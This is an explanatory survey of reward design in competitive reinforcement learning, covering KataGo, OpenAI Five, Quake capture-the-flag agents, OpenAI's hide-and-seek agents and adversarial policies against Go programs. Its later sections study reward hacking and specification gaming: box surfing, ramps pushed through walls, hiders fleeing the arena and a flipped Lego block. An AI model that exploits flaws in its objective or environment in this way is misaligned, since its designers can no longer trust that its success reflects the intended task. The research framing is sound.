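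Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, took the margin into account in KataGo, a program that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. KataGo's search maximizes the sum of two numbers. One is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The other depends on the final score difference, x:

u(x) = c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here b is the width of the board, which is 19 at full size, and x₀ is the score difference the network predicts at the start of the search. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that.

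The arctangent flattens out in both directions, so u stays between −c and c. With c = 0.4, finishing 19 points better than expected adds 0.2, and finishing 57 points better adds only 0.32. Any win is therefore worth at least 0.6 and any loss at most −0.6, so no margin can make a loss worth more than a win. Wu wanted to reward likely, modest improvements in the score without making the program play for huge gains that probably won't happen. Moving x₀ to the expected score keeps the curve steepest where the game is likely to end. If x₀ stayed at zero, an extra point would add about one-eleventh as much to u when the program was 60 points ahead as it would in an even game.

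KataGo can still choose risky moves that AlphaZero would not. Suppose its predicted result is a 1-point win and one move guarantees that result, which is worth exactly 1. Another move wins by 20 points if it works, which is worth 1.2, and loses by 1 point if it fails, which is worth about −1.03. The risky move has the higher expected value if it works more than about 91% of the time.

Wu accepted this trade-off because he wanted KataGo to be useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games, in which the weaker player gets free moves at the start. A program that counts only wins has little basis for choosing a move when it begins far behind, since every move looks like a loss. Someone reviewing a game also wants to know which moves lost points, even after the winner is clear.

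KataGo also uses the score in another way, without changing its goals or rewarding any particular way of playing. During training, the network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point on the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction will be wrong in that corner. These extra predictions give the network more information about each game, and Wu found that they noticeably sped up learning, even late in training.

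Schmidt and colleagues wanted to avoid formulas like Wu's, which require the designer to decide how much a bigger win is worth. Their method needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, such as a fast win, a slow win, a draw, a slow loss and a fast loss. The reward for a game is the fraction of recent training games that ended worse for the same side.

Suppose that 100 recent games included 50 wins, 10 draws and 40 losses, and that a new win is faster than 30 of the earlier wins. It beats 80 of the 100 outcomes, so its reward is 0.8. If the program later learns to win faster, the same win will beat fewer recent outcomes and get a lower reward. The network therefore learns to predict the outcome rather than the reward, and the program looks up the current reward for that outcome.

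The researchers tested this on a small game with a known perfect strategy. Two chess kings start at opposite ends of a board three squares wide and nine long, and a player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end. A program trained only on wins, draws and losses took a long time to stop making moves that kept a winning position but delayed the win, and some of its games against a perfect player ran out of time. Even at the end of training, it didn't hold out as long as possible in lost positions.

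A hand-tuned reward for fast wins soon led to perfect play, but the researchers used the same formula to grade the programs. The ranking method, which didn't need a preset value for speed, started slowly because it had no past games to compare with, then improved quickly.

But a ranking still determines how much risk the program will accept, and that depends on which games happen to be in the recent record. If one side has won 90 of its last 100 games, its slowest win beats only the 10 losses and earns 0.1, while its fastest earns nearly 1. The program would then pass up a guaranteed slow win for a coin toss between its fastest win and a loss. Schmidt and colleagues describe a variant that adds a gap between the scores for losses and wins, but the designer has to choose its size. In their small game, a program can learn to play perfectly and has no need to gamble, so the experiment shows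 little about how the method would handle risk in Go.

### Wrestlers that can't stand up

*Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues, 2017) uses agents with simulated physical bodies, either humanoids or four-legged "ants". In the sumo contest, an agent wins by knocking its opponent over or pushing it out of the ring. In another contest, one agent takes a penalty kick and the other defends the goal. The winner gets 1,000 and the loser gets −1,000. In sumo, both agents get −1,000 for a draw, so they can't do well by avoiding each other.

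The agents start by moving their joints at random. To be rewarded for a goal, a kicker would have to walk to the ball and get it past a defender, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. A learning algorithm that makes rewarded moves more likely can't improve the agents if they never receive a reward.

Bansal and colleagues therefore began with reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. In sumo, a humanoid got 5 for every step its body was upright and lost 5 for every step it wasn't. The researchers subtracted its distance from the centre of the ring and small costs for effort and impacts. They then faded these rewards out:

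reward = α × shaping + (1 − α) × result

The reward for the result is zero until the contest ends. The factor α, which weights the shaping reward, fell steadily to zero over 500 training rounds, or 1,000 for penalty kicks, so shaping typically lasted for only 10–15% of the run.

To see whether fading out the shaping reward mattered, the researchers trained other agents on the full shaping reward plus the result throughout. They played the two kinds against each other at several points in training, 800 games each time, and the agents with fading rewards won by a clear margin. In sumo, the agents that kept the full shaping reward learned only to stand up and move to the centre of the ring. In the penalty contest, their defender learned to stay on its feet but not to defend, and their kicker carried the ball towards the goal with its body, which a good defender could easily stop.

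The size of the rewards helps explain why some wrestlers just stood still. The learning algorithm multiplies a reward by 0.995 for each step of delay. A humanoid that stands at the centre indefinitely can therefore collect a discounted total of up to 5/(1 − 0.995) = 1,000, before small penalties for effort. Winning immediately would also earn it 1,000, but fighting puts it at risk of falling over.

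The agents whose shaping rewards had faded learned several behaviors that no intermediate reward had directly rewarded. Humanoids in sumo learned to stand stably and knock opponents over with their heads. In one run, an agent learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring.

The researchers also tested a sumo wrestler outside the contest by pushing it with simulated wind. Under the weakest wind, it stayed up for an average of 372 out of a possible 500 steps, compared with 179 for an agent trained to walk. Under the strongest, the averages were 123 and 95. The wrestler had therefore learned balance skills that were useful outside the ring, though it had also had more reason than the walker to practise being pushed.

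The final reward in this work sometimes depended on the style of play as well as the result. A successful defender got an extra 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end, because the researchers found that this produced more realistic-looking defending.

Designers still start with easier tasks. The sumo contest in *HARL-A* (2025), a benchmark for robots that compete in simulation, has three stages. A four-legged robot learns to walk to a target, then to push a block out of the ring, and only then faces an opponent. In the last stage the reward depends on who leaves the ring, and a draw earns nothing. The robot earns rewards for walking only before the contest starts, so it can't collect them instead of fighting.

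### Rewards that cancel out

Another way to keep shaping from changing the goal is to restrict its form. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell set out the standard rule in 1999. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives every state of the game a number for how promising it looks. When an agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an additional reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

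The discount factor γ is the number by which the algorithm multiplies a reward for each step of delay, such as the wrestlers' 0.995.

Suppose Φ is the piece lead in a game of checkers, γ is 1, and Φ is zero once the game is over. If the lead goes from 0 to 1, stays at 1, and rises to 3 before the game ends, the added rewards are 1, 0, 2 and −3, which sum to zero. The agent gets immediate credit for capturing pieces, which speeds up learning, but the −3 at the end cancels that credit.

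The same thing happens with a discount. If a game passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the added rewards are worth

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) in the third, and so on. This leaves γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Since Φ is zero at the end of the game, the sum is −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't affect because it depends only on where the game started. Every strategy's total changes by the same amount, so the best strategy is still the best.

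In 2011, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended this result to games with several learners. If the other players' strategies are fixed, shaping changes the value of each of an agent's strategies by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so its best response does not change. Since this is true of every player, the shaped game has the same equilibria as the original, even if each player has a different potential.

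Shaping can still change what the agents learn. It affects what they try early in training, and in a game with several equilibria they may settle on a different one than they would have without shaping. Devlin and Kudenko found that this could happen in practice.

A bonus for an action doesn't have the same guarantee because the agent never has to give it back. A strategy that repeats the action collects more, and the extra reward can outweigh the reward for winning. In the closet-and-attic game, which ends after one search, a potential-based reward would be the same wherever the seeker looked, so it couldn't have produced the attic bonus.

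The wrestlers' reward for standing had a similar problem, because they received it again at every step. If standing had a potential of 5 and lying down a potential of 0, a wrestler would gain about 5 for getting up and lose 5 for falling. While it stood still, it would receive 0.995 × 5 − 5 = −0.025 per step, so it would have no reason to stand in the ring just to collect points.

### OpenAI Five's reward table

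Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base. A game takes about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system meant to beat professional players. Its developers rewarded it for winning and for many other things that Dota players generally consider good. Team members used their knowledge of the game to choose the rewards at the start of the project and made only minor changes later.

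| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Being in the wrong lane | −0.15 per second | The hero concerned |

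The −0.6 penalty for killing an enemy offsets part of the reward for the large amount of gold and experience that a kill brings. The reward for health follows a curved scale, with a maximum of 2 for going from nearly dead to full health. Losing the first half of a hero's health costs about 0.56 and losing the second half costs about 1.44, so a hero has more reason to avoid damage when it is already weak.

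The table lists a larger reward for destroying a barracks than for winning, but the researchers multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. A barracks destroyed after 30 minutes is therefore worth only 6 × 0.6³, or about 1.3, and after the first four minutes nothing in the table is worth more than the win. Heroes become much more powerful as the game goes on, so without this correction the late game would have produced most of the reward and dominated training.

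Berner and colleagues then subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward. If a hero gains 100 gold, it gets 0.6 and each of the five enemies gets −0.12, so the two teams' rewards add up to zero. This prevents both teams from earning high rewards in a long, quiet game where everyone collects gold, because equal gains cancel out. But subtraction doesn't make the rewards a better measure of winning, so a team can still earn reward by getting ahead on gold when it should be attacking the base.

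The researchers also had to decide how far teammates should share rewards. They used a number called team spirit, τ, to mix a hero's own reward with the team average:

hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

If one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, then at τ = 0.5 that hero receives 0.6 and each teammate receives 0.1. At τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The researchers ultimately wanted τ at 1 so that heroes would act for the whole team, but lower values early in training gave each hero clearer feedback on its own fighting.

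Berner and colleagues modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but they note that its guarantees do not apply. One reason, shown in the table, is that a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing the gold. The health reward, by contrast, goes up and down with a hero's health, much as a potential would.

To see how much the extra rewards mattered, the researchers trained a smaller version only on winning and losing. It learned to beat a hand-written program consistently, though they had expected little from it. It reached 155 on their rating scale, where a player that moves at random scores 0, the hand-written program about 100, and the version that beat the world champions 254. A player rated 10 points above its opponent wins about 85% of the time. The version trained only on results needed far more games than the one trained with the extra rewards.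 It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights later in the game.

The version trained on results alone also needed a longer time horizon, which the researchers set to an hour. The shaped version discounted future rewards over about three minutes, so at the start of a 45-minute game the final win counted for less than a millionth of its value. The agent therefore had to learn its opening play almost entirely from the intermediate rewards. Because the horizon changed along with the rewards, the experiment compares two training setups and doesn't isolate the effect of the reward table.

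The full system beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none in April 2019. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, including 3,140 that its human opponents abandoned. The extra rewards didn't prevent very strong play, but the researchers never trained a full-sized version without them, so nobody knows how strong the system would have become if rewarded only for winning or losing.

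### Letting the rewards evolve

DeepMind's capture-the-flag agents used intermediate rewards too, but the researchers didn't set their values by hand. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play in pairs in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. A player scores by taking the flag from the other team's base and carrying it home. Players can tag opponents, who then drop the flag if they are carrying it and return to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

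Quake already has a points system, with 6 points for capturing the flag and smaller rewards for helping. An attacker who picks up the flag gets 1 point. A defender who tags the attacker gets 2, and another 1 for returning the flag. The flag is then back where it started and neither team has scored a capture, but the players have earned 4 points between them. Two copies of an agent trained on points could in principle earn many points by repeating this cycle all game, without either getting closer to winning. Jaderberg and colleagues don't report that their agents did so.

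They instead trained 30 agents at once and gave each its own reward for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or getting tagged. Learning took place at two levels:

1. Each agent learned by reinforcement to maximize its own rewards for these events.
2. From time to time, the system compared two agents and estimated from their match results how likely one was to beat the other. If one was clearly weaker, it copied the stronger agent's network, rewards and learning settings.
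3. After copying, each reward or setting had a 5% chance of changing, usually by 20% up or down. The agent then played 1,000 games before any further changes.

An agent that collected many rewards but lost its matches would be replaced, so only rewards that helped agents win could spread. The researchers still provided a good deal of guidance by choosing the 13 events and deciding which were good and which were bad. Every later change multiplied a value by 0.8 or 1.2, so evolution could make a penalty larger or smaller but never turn it into a reward.

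Agents trained only on winning and losing learned nothing. Agents trained through self-play with Quake's standard points learned, but stopped improving below the level of strong human players. The agents with evolved rewards far exceeded that level, and a pair of them captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. These agents also had a different network and a varied population of opponents, so the evolved rewards don't explain the whole improvement. Jaderberg and colleagues also tested intermediate versions, and the full combination performed best.

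A reward for winning alone taught the capture-the-flag agents nothing, although it worked in Dota 2. One likely reason is the discount. They acted 15 times a second and multiplied future rewards by 0.99 at each step, so a win one minute away counted for about one ten-thousandth of its value. Berner and colleagues had extended their horizon to an hour for this kind of reward.

The choice of game may also have mattered. In capture the flag, if no beginner can carry a flag home, the match is a draw and everyone's reward is zero. In Dota 2, computer-controlled soldiers from each team steadily march on the enemy base, so one base will probably fall eventually even if the players are very bad. That gives them a win or a loss to learn from.

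## Hide-and-seek with a reward for staying out of sight, 2019

In 2019, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with boxes, ramps and walls. They wanted to see whether competition alone would lead the agents to use these objects as tools, so they gave no reward for touching them. As in the pursuit-and-evasion experiments of the 1990s, each side's score depended on an opponent that was also learning.

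### A point for every step out of sight

A game lasts 240 steps. The first 96 are a preparation phase, in which the seekers can't move and nobody scores. On each of the remaining 144 steps, every hider gets a reward of 1 if no seeker can see any hider, and −1 otherwise. Every seeker gets the opposite reward. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square gets −10.

Each team has one to three agents. The teams share the arena with three to nine movable boxes, two ramps, and walls and rooms whose layout changes from game to game. An agent sees anything in a 135-degree cone in front of it unless something blocks the view. It can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

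Unlike the simulated wrestlers, the hide-and-seek agents needed no extra rewards to get started. A hider that wanders behind a wall by accident earns reward, so the learning algorithm can learn from the first games onward.

The team scoring encourages hiders to look after each other, since a hidden hider still gets −1 while a teammate is in view. Suppose each hider is out of sight 90% of the time, independently of the others. A single hider then averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per step. Three hiders are all out of sight only 73% of the time, so they average about 0.46. Hiders learned to share the work, often each bringing a box to the place where they were building. In the last stage of training, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider during the preparation phase, and teams of three locked 36% more. The rule is easier on seekers, because one seeker with one hider in view earns the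 full reward for the whole team, and finding a second hider adds nothing to it.

The preparation phase gives hiders time to build before anyone can chase them. It is unrewarded, so their actions during it matter only through their effect on later rewards. The learning algorithm multiplied rewards by 0.998 for each step of delay, so at the start of a game, a point on the last step counted for about 62% of its value. With the factor of 0.99 that the capture-the-flag agents used, it would have counted for about 9%, and hiders would have had much less reason to prepare.

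The penalty for leaving the square has to outweigh the benefit of hiding. A hider that runs out of sight scores 2 more per step than one in plain view. If the −10 applies on every step outside the square, running away scores 1 − 10 = −9 per step, far worse than the −1 for being in view. A one-time penalty of 10 would hardly matter, because staying out of sight for a whole game scores up to 2 × 144 = 288 more than standing in view.

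### Six strategies in 458 million games

At first, the hiders crudely ran away and the seekers chased them. As the seekers got better at chasing, running earned the hiders less.

After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters. They pushed boxes together or against walls during the preparation phase, locked them, and stayed inside. Even a seeker that had become good at chasing now got −1 on every step.

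After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to push a ramp up to the shelter, climb it and jump in. From then on, a shelter protected the hiders only if the seekers couldn't bring a ramp to it. Within about 10 million games, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building a shelter. In a simpler arena where nobody could lock a ramp, the hiders pulled the ramp into their room and then blocked the doorways with boxes.

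Baker and colleagues had expected no further stages after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. But after about 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, get onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The researchers called this box surfing. It worked because the simulator lets an agent move itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and if the agent holds the box beneath it, the box moves too. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes as well as the ramps before building.

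Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which draws on interviews with the researchers, puts the start of surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games, and the hiders' response at 458 million. About three-quarters of the training therefore came after the hiders had learned to deal with ramps. Anyone who had stopped the training at 300 million games would have seen four strategies and no sign of more.

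How far the agents got also depended on training choices unrelated to the reward. The standard setup used 64,000 short chunks of play for each small update and took 132 million games, or 34 hours, to reach the ramp defence. With 16,000 or 8,000 chunks, the agents never reached it. The standard setup also let the network that estimates future reward see the whole arena during training, although the agents could not. Without this full view, agents trained with the same amount of computation got only as far as using ramps.

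### The same reward in a plainer arena

Every game had a different arena, which made the task broader and might have been expected to slow learning down. Baker and colleagues found the reverse when they removed the variety piece by piece, keeping the reward the same:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
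| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In the fifth and sixth rows, the hiders' second strategy was to run away carrying a box as a shield, which was cruder than building a shelter.

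The researchers conclude that randomness helps agents discover tools, since only a very specific series of actions with a box or ramp leads to more reward. The table supports a narrower conclusion. Fixing the number and shape of the boxes, and playing one against one, caused no drop as long as the walls stayed. The drop came when the walls were removed, and walls do more than add variety, because they form half of many shelters and the outer ones limit how far a hider can run. An arena without walls is a different game, in which running away with a shield may be a good strategy.

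Walls don't fully explain the results either, because larger teams reached four stages without them. Small changes, such as giving each agent its own lock instead of a team lock or changing the minimum number of long boxes, could also greatly increase the training needed. The reward therefore only partly determined the agents' behavior. With the same points for the same outcome, agents learned to build forts, use ramps and surf in one arena, while in another a hider learned to run with a box.

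### Why the reward curve was a poor guide

Apart from the penalty for leaving, this game is zero-sum, so the reward curve shows which side is ahead but not whether either is improving, a common weakness of self-play scores. The curve was also misleading in the final stage, when the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned their most thorough defence, locking the boxes to prevent surfing. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time before they had locked all the boxes.

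Ratings such as Elo, which chess players use, do better because they compare a policy with earlier versions of itself or with other policies. They can show that the agents are getting stronger, but not whether a stronger team has invented something or become quicker at what it already did.

The researchers also recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents had locked by the end of each phase. These figures followed the stages quite well. Boxes moved much more during the preparation phase once the hiders had started building, and ramps moved more during the chase once the seekers had learned to climb them. But surfing increased box movement only slightly, and the distance a box moved doesn't show where it went. Researchers also have to think of each statistic beforehand, which is difficult for a strategy they don't expect.

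### Five tests outside the game

The researchers' proposed solution was to give the agents new tasks with the same kinds of object. They compared how quickly and how well three groups learned these tasks: agents trained on hide-and-seek, agents trained alone with a reward for novelty, and agents starting from scratch.

The novelty reward was 0.1/√N for reaching a state that the agent had been in N times, so it fell from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth. Its effect depended on what the designer counted as a state. The agents moved boxes a lot when a state was just the position of the boxes on the floor, but far less when it covered everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe. Baker and colleagues argue that self-play is better suited to complex worlds, because nobody has to pick out the interesting features by hand. This is true of the reward, but the designers did choose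 the locks, ramps, walls and preparation phase, and in their own experiments some of these choices decided whether the agents built anything.

| Test | What the agent must do | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object Counting | Watch six boxes slide out of sight and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than the novelty group |
| Lock and Return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
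| Sequential Lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from Blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter Construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as agents starting from scratch, but learned slightly more slowly |

Hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the five tests. Surprisingly, they had no advantage in building a shelter around a cylinder (last row), even though building shelters was one of the main ways to score in the hundreds of millions of games they had played.

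Testing agents from different stages of training made the results harder to explain. On Lock and Return, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first, so their memory for places seems to have improved. On the two building tests, the stage made little difference, and agents that had only learned to run and chase did about as well as those that had built forts. On Object Counting, first-stage agents did best, and later ones lost the ability.

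Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled with the rest of what they had learned for the new training to separate them. The test setup may also have been a cause. The agents normally see how much time is left in the preparation phase, when hiders do most of their building. In the tests this number was always zero, as it is in hide-and-seek once that phase has ended. New training could correct for this, but the setup may have put the agents at a disadvantage on the skill they had practised most. Either way, the agents built shelters in the game without learning a general ability to build them. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the agents' behaviour seemed humanlike but that it wasn't clear their knowledge was organised in a humanlike way.

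### Food to eat and food to guard

The researchers next changed the success measure. To test whether a second reward could influence where the hiders built, they put five food pellets near the centre of the arena. After the preparation phase, each pellet could give the hiders 1 extra point per step, but only while a hider was close enough and could see it and the seekers could see none of the hiders.

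That last condition made the reward safe. Food could be worth up to 5 points a step and hiding only 1, so an ordinary bonus for eating might have led hiders to eat in full view, much as the reward for standing had kept some wrestlers from fighting. Because a hider in view got nothing for eating, hiders could collect the larger reward only by doing well at the original task. They learned to build their fort around the food. They went through the first four stages as before, and the amount they ate rose and fell with how well their forts held up. It levelled off when the seekers discovered ramps and rose again when the hiders learned to move the ramps.

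In a harder version, there was one pellet. When a hider got close, it disappeared and another appeared somewhere else in a central square. The hiders could keep eating only if their fort covered the whole square. Whether they learned to build such a fort depended on the square's size:

- When its side was one-sixth of the arena's, they learned after about 15 billion samples of experience.
- At one-fifth, they needed about 45 billion.
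- At one-quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

A short calculation suggests why the behaviour disappeared so abruptly. Suppose pellets appear evenly across the square, the hiders never leave their fort, and the fort covers a share p of the square. Each new pellet lands inside with probability p, and the hiders eat nothing more once one lands outside, so they eat p/(1 − p) pellets on average. A fort covering half the square yields 1 pellet and one covering 90% yields 9, while staying out of sight for the whole game is worth 144. Nearly all the benefit comes from covering the last small part of the square. Agents that learn by small improvements get almost nothing for building a slightly larger fort, and they risk leaving a hole in it.

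The third variant dropped the reward for hiding. The arena had 50 food pellets spread over a central square with sides two-thirds as long as the arena's. Each time a seeker collected a pellet, all the seekers got 3 points and all the hiders lost 3. Three hiders had seven long boxes and 100 steps of preparation to protect the food from two seekers. After the preparation phase, hiders also lost a point for being too close to the outer wall, to keep them near the food. The hiders couldn't move for the last 60 of the game's 200 steps.

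After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to find the seekers during the preparation phase, push them into a corner and wall them in with the boxes. Two hiders did the pushing. The third followed far enough behind to leave them room to get out, and brought up a box as soon as they had finished. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible, but they never did.

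Trapping the seekers in a corner protects the food with much less wall. A wall around the central square would have to be 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7, times as long as one side of the arena, while a corner already provides two sides of the trap. The strategy also shows how loosely the reward matched what the designers wanted. They had hoped for a big fort, but the scoring gave no credit for building one, and the seekers in the corner ate no food. The strategy relied on a gap in the rules, which kept the seekers from moving during the preparation phase but let the hiders move them.

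The researchers tried other versions of the wall penalty:

| When hiders lose a point for being near the wall | Samples needed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | One hider stayed in the trap with the seekers |
| After the preparation phase | 70 billion | All the hiders got out before the penalty began |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers |

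Each extension of the penalty doubled the training needed, but the hiders kept the same plan. The penalty depended on where they stood, so they learned to carry out the plan from somewhere else. Fixing the seekers to the floor during the preparation phase would have prevented the plan directly.

### A wrong reward or a wrong world

Box surfing can be read as inventive play under a sound reward or as reward hacking through a flaw in the simulator. The researchers have supported both readings. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that surfing had surprised the team and that its appearance was "exciting". When OpenAI announced the results, it counted surfing among the six strategies and said the researchers hadn't known their environment supported some of them. But Baker and colleagues also list surfing among the ways agents exploited inaccuracies in the design, and call for environments without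 these unwanted behaviours.

Mistakes in the reward are easy to confuse with mistakes in the rules of the simulated world. A reward is wrong if an agent can earn it for something the designer doesn't want, even in a world that works as the designer supposed. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that should have stacked a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the red block upside down instead. A more accurate simulator wouldn't have helped, because real blocks can be turned over too. The rules are wrong if the reward is for the right outcome but the simulator lets the agent reach it in a way the designer assumed was impossible.

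By this test, surfing is a fault in the simulated world. A seeker that surfs to a fort and sees the hiders inside has done what the reward was meant to encourage. The designers wanted seekers to get into forts, so they had no reason to reduce the reward for it. If agents could propel themselves only while touching the ground, surfing would disappear and the rest of the game could stay the same.

Hiders also found a fault to exploit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of cases in which AI systems surprised their developers, describes how hiders pushed a ramp into the corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. Hiders had already learned to put ramps out of use by locking them at the edge. Both methods had the same aim and the same reward, but only locking would work in a real playground, where ramps can't pass through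 walls. Packt Hub, a technology site that covered the announcement, lists another case, in which seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air.

Escaping the arena is harder to classify. In early versions, the playing area had no edge. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders used their head start to pick up a wall and run backwards with it forever. This blocked the seekers' view, so the hiders always won. Packt Hub reports that without a penalty for leaving, hiders learned to run endlessly only in rare cases. The two accounts may describe different versions of the arena, which would fit the finding that hiders ran with a shield in some layouts but not in others.

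Running away from a seeker behind a large board is physically possible, unlike surfing. It breaks a rule that children take for granted, that everyone stays in the playground, but the designers hadn't yet programmed that rule. They added it both to the world, by building walls, and to the reward, by penalizing agents for leaving. Dharna and colleagues put the case under flawed environments because the designers repaired both the environment and the objective, but say it would fit equally well in their chapter on flawed objectives. In the simpler arena, Baker and colleagues also penalized agents for carrying objects outside.

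Krakovna and colleagues instead count the training environment as part of the task's specification, along with the reward, so they consider exploiting a simulator bug to be specification gaming. They argue that the bug matters less than the mistaken assumption behind it, which the designer may not have noticed making. A traffic-control system could fail in the same way if its designers assumed that the road network's software had no security holes. They also see no objective line between an exploit and a brilliant solution such as AlphaGo's Move 37, which expert players hadn't foreseen, because the distinction depends on what the designer wanted.

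That is a good reason not to treat "reward hacking" as a property of the behaviour alone. But the two kinds of mistake still need different fixes. A penalty makes the unwanted action less rewarding but leaves it possible, and the food-guarding hiders showed how large a penalty a good enough strategy can offset. Changing the rules of the world removes the action, provided the designer knows about it.

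How to judge surfing also depends on what the experiment is meant to show. Baker and colleagues claim that competition keeps creating new problems for agents to solve, and surfing is good evidence for this because it forced the hiders to find a new defence. They also claim that competition can lead to physically grounded skills that are relevant to humans. Surfing doesn't support that claim, because no robot could copy it. The sixth stage is a sensible defence, but against a physically impossible attack, so most of the evidence for this claim comes from the first four stages.

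Surfing took about 380 million games to appear, and the runs with the smallest updates never even learned to deal with ramps, so a smaller experiment might never have revealed the flaw in the simulator. Krakovna and colleagues expect accurate specifications to matter more as learning algorithms improve, because a weak algorithm may miss a loophole that a strong one finds.

### Pretrained players, 2026

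*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS, returns to hide-and-seek but uses a pretrained AI model instead of networks that start from random weights. One hider arranges the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Each player sees the arena only through first-person images, which a neural network generates from the simulator's geometry, and acts by writing short Python programs.

The agents learn from written notes. After every round of five games, each side reviews its own programs and the images it saw, identifies what went wrong, and adds lessons to a set of files called a playbook, which the next round's agents read before they play. In the recorded run, which began with empty playbooks, hiders were building a shelter from panels by round 4, and seekers were carrying a ramp to a wall and climbing over by round 10. One seeker jumped, fell short, moved the ramp closer and tried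 again.

That is at most 20 and 50 games, compared with 25 million and 100 million in 2019. *AgentGarten* presents this in its abstract as a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but its discussion rightly warns against treating the numbers as a direct ratio. The 2019 agents had to discover what a wall was, whereas a pretrained model already has a general idea of shelters and ramps, and its training data may well have included accounts of the original experiment, which was widely reported. It had to learn how to carry out such plans from the images it was given.

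This was also a single run, with one player on each side and a different learning method, so it doesn't test whether the 2019 sequence would repeat. Competition played a much smaller role in it, because a model with prior knowledge of what ramps are for can try one as soon as it meets a wall. In 2019, the seekers had no use for a ramp until the hiders had built something to climb into, and tens of millions of games passed before the seekers learned to use one.

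## Choosing opponents and testing outside the training pair, 2017 to 2026

A policy can do well against the opponent it trains with and still lose badly to a new one. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that always chooses rock draws every game against a copy of itself and loses every game against a player that always chooses paper.

Training against the copy does little to correct this. Every game is a draw, so every reward is zero, which gives the learning algorithm no basis for favoring any move. If the player sometimes tried paper, it would learn that paper wins, but it might then always choose paper, which is just as narrow. In Go, the equivalent of paper may be a long, peculiar plan that neither copy ever tries.

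### The worst case

A policy's exploitability, its loss to the opponent best suited to beat it, is:

exploitability of π = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average payoff of an opponent π′ against the policy π, and v is that opponent's average payoff when both sides play an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is zero. Against a player that always chooses rock, rock earns 0, scissors earns −1 and paper earns 1. The maximum is 1, so the player's exploitability is 1 − 0 = 1, the worst possible. A player that chooses rock half the time and each of the other moves a quarter of the time loses an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game to an opponent that always chooses paper. A player that mixes all three moves equally has an exploitability of zero.

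Nobody can compute the best result any opponent could get against a given Go policy, since Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers can train an opponent to beat that policy and measure how well the opponent does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) points out that this gives a lower bound, since a stronger opponent might do better.

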